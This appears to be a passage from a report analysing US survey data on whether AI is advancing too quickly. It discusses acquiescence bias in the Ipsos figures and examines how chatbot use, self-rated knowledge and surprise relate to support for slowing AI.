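If 66% of respondents agree that AI development should slow down, but a tenth of all respondents would agree with any statement, support among the rest is 62%. That support is 58% if a fifth would agree with anything, and falls to half only if about a third would.

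The AIMS items on regulation that slows AI suggest a much smaller share. In the model, support on the original wording and opposition on the reversed wording should add up to 100% plus a. They added up to 108%, so a is about 8% and t for the Ipsos result is 63%.

Another result in the same Ipsos survey suggests that acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, may have inflated support for a slowdown more than this. According to the release, about four in ten respondents agreed that AI would create more jobs than it destroys. In Quinnipiac University's poll that month, only 7% expected AI to increase the number of job opportunities, while 70% expected a decrease. If acquiescence caused the entire difference, about 35% of Ipsos's respondents would agree with either statement regardless of their views, and only 47% of the rest would really want AI to slow down.

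That is surely an overestimate. Quinnipiac also let people answer that AI wouldn't make much difference to jobs, and the samples differ. Further down, Ipsos describes a jobs statement differently, as one about whether AI's benefits outweigh the potential for job loss. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to rely on the 66% alone as evidence of a majority.

The evidence that a majority wants slower AI development doesn't depend on agree-or-disagree questions. The 2026 questions about pace didn't give people a statement to agree with, so a habit of agreeing can't explain the majorities they found. AIPI got its lowest figures when it did use an agree-or-disagree statement.

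### Whether people who use AI are less worried

Americans have become more familiar with AI without becoming comfortable with its speed. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, when 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Gottfried and colleagues note that Pew changed the wording between the two surveys. In 2024, Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had *ever used* one, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

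Many of the adults who answered "too quickly" must use chatbots. Only 51% of adults don't use them, so even if every non-user gave that answer, the other 12 of the 63 percentage points would have to come from users. That would be about a quarter of all users. The true share is probably much higher, since it's very unlikely that every non-user gave the same answer.

A direct test would compare chatbot users' and non-users' answers on pace. Pew's age groups allow an indirect one, since the youngest and oldest adults differ by 43 points in chatbot use but by at most 4 points on pace. If chatbot use were the only relevant difference between these age groups, users and non-users would differ on pace by at most about 9 points. Sampling error could raise that limit to about 20 points, and the true difference may be larger than the age groups suggest because young adults are more pessimistic about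 AI.

Most Asian Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, even though they use AI more than other groups and expect more good from it. According to Pew Research Center (2026), about six in ten or more hold this view, much like White and Hispanic adults. Pew also found that 70% of Asian adults use chatbots and about half do so daily. They are the only racial or ethnic group in which more people expect AI to affect them positively (41%) than negatively (20%). Pew's figures for this group cover only English speakers.

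Using AI or expecting to gain from it doesn't seem to stop people from thinking it is moving too fast. A bookkeeper may save hours a week with a chatbot and still worry that her firm will soon need fewer bookkeepers. In Pew's survey, 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% thought they hurt it, so most users evidently see some benefit.

People who don't use chatbots may have thought less about AI. Six in ten of them cite lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots. But they may still have encountered AI, since 60% of all adults read the AI summaries above search results, and people can see AI's effects on a workplace or a school without using it themselves.

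Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to make people less concerned. Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults how much they felt they knew about AI. Half of those who answered "a great deal" were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who answered "hardly anything". The groups had only about 200 and 265 people, but the difference is larger than sampling error would usually produce. The first group was also more likely to be very excited about AI (12% compared with 3%), so knowledge seems to go with stronger feelings in both directions. People rated their own knowledge, and some of the most confident may be wrong.

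### Surprise and disapproval

Quinnipiac also asked whether AI development was moving faster than people had expected. About half (51%) said it was, 38% said it was moving about as fast as expected and 8% said it was slower. These answers compare AI's speed with what people expected, not with what they would like, so the 51% isn't further evidence that people want a slowdown.

People can welcome progress that surprises them or dislike progress they expected. Someone who has expected and dreaded rapid AI progress for years, and now sees it moving as fast as she expected, would answer "about as fast" to Quinnipiac and "too quickly" to Pew.

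In Public First's poll of March 2023, 42% thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, but only 33% wanted to slow it down, so at least 9% were surprised by the pace and didn't want to slow it down. If the Pew and Quinnipiac samples from 2026 are comparable, at least 12% of adults that year thought AI was advancing too quickly without finding it faster than expected.

But the two answers do seem related. 56% of women said AI was advancing faster than they expected, compared with 45% of men, and the gap between them on Pew's pace question was almost the same size. Surprise may make some people uneasy because they have had no time to prepare. If so, the majority could shrink as people get used to the pace, or grow if AI surprises them again.
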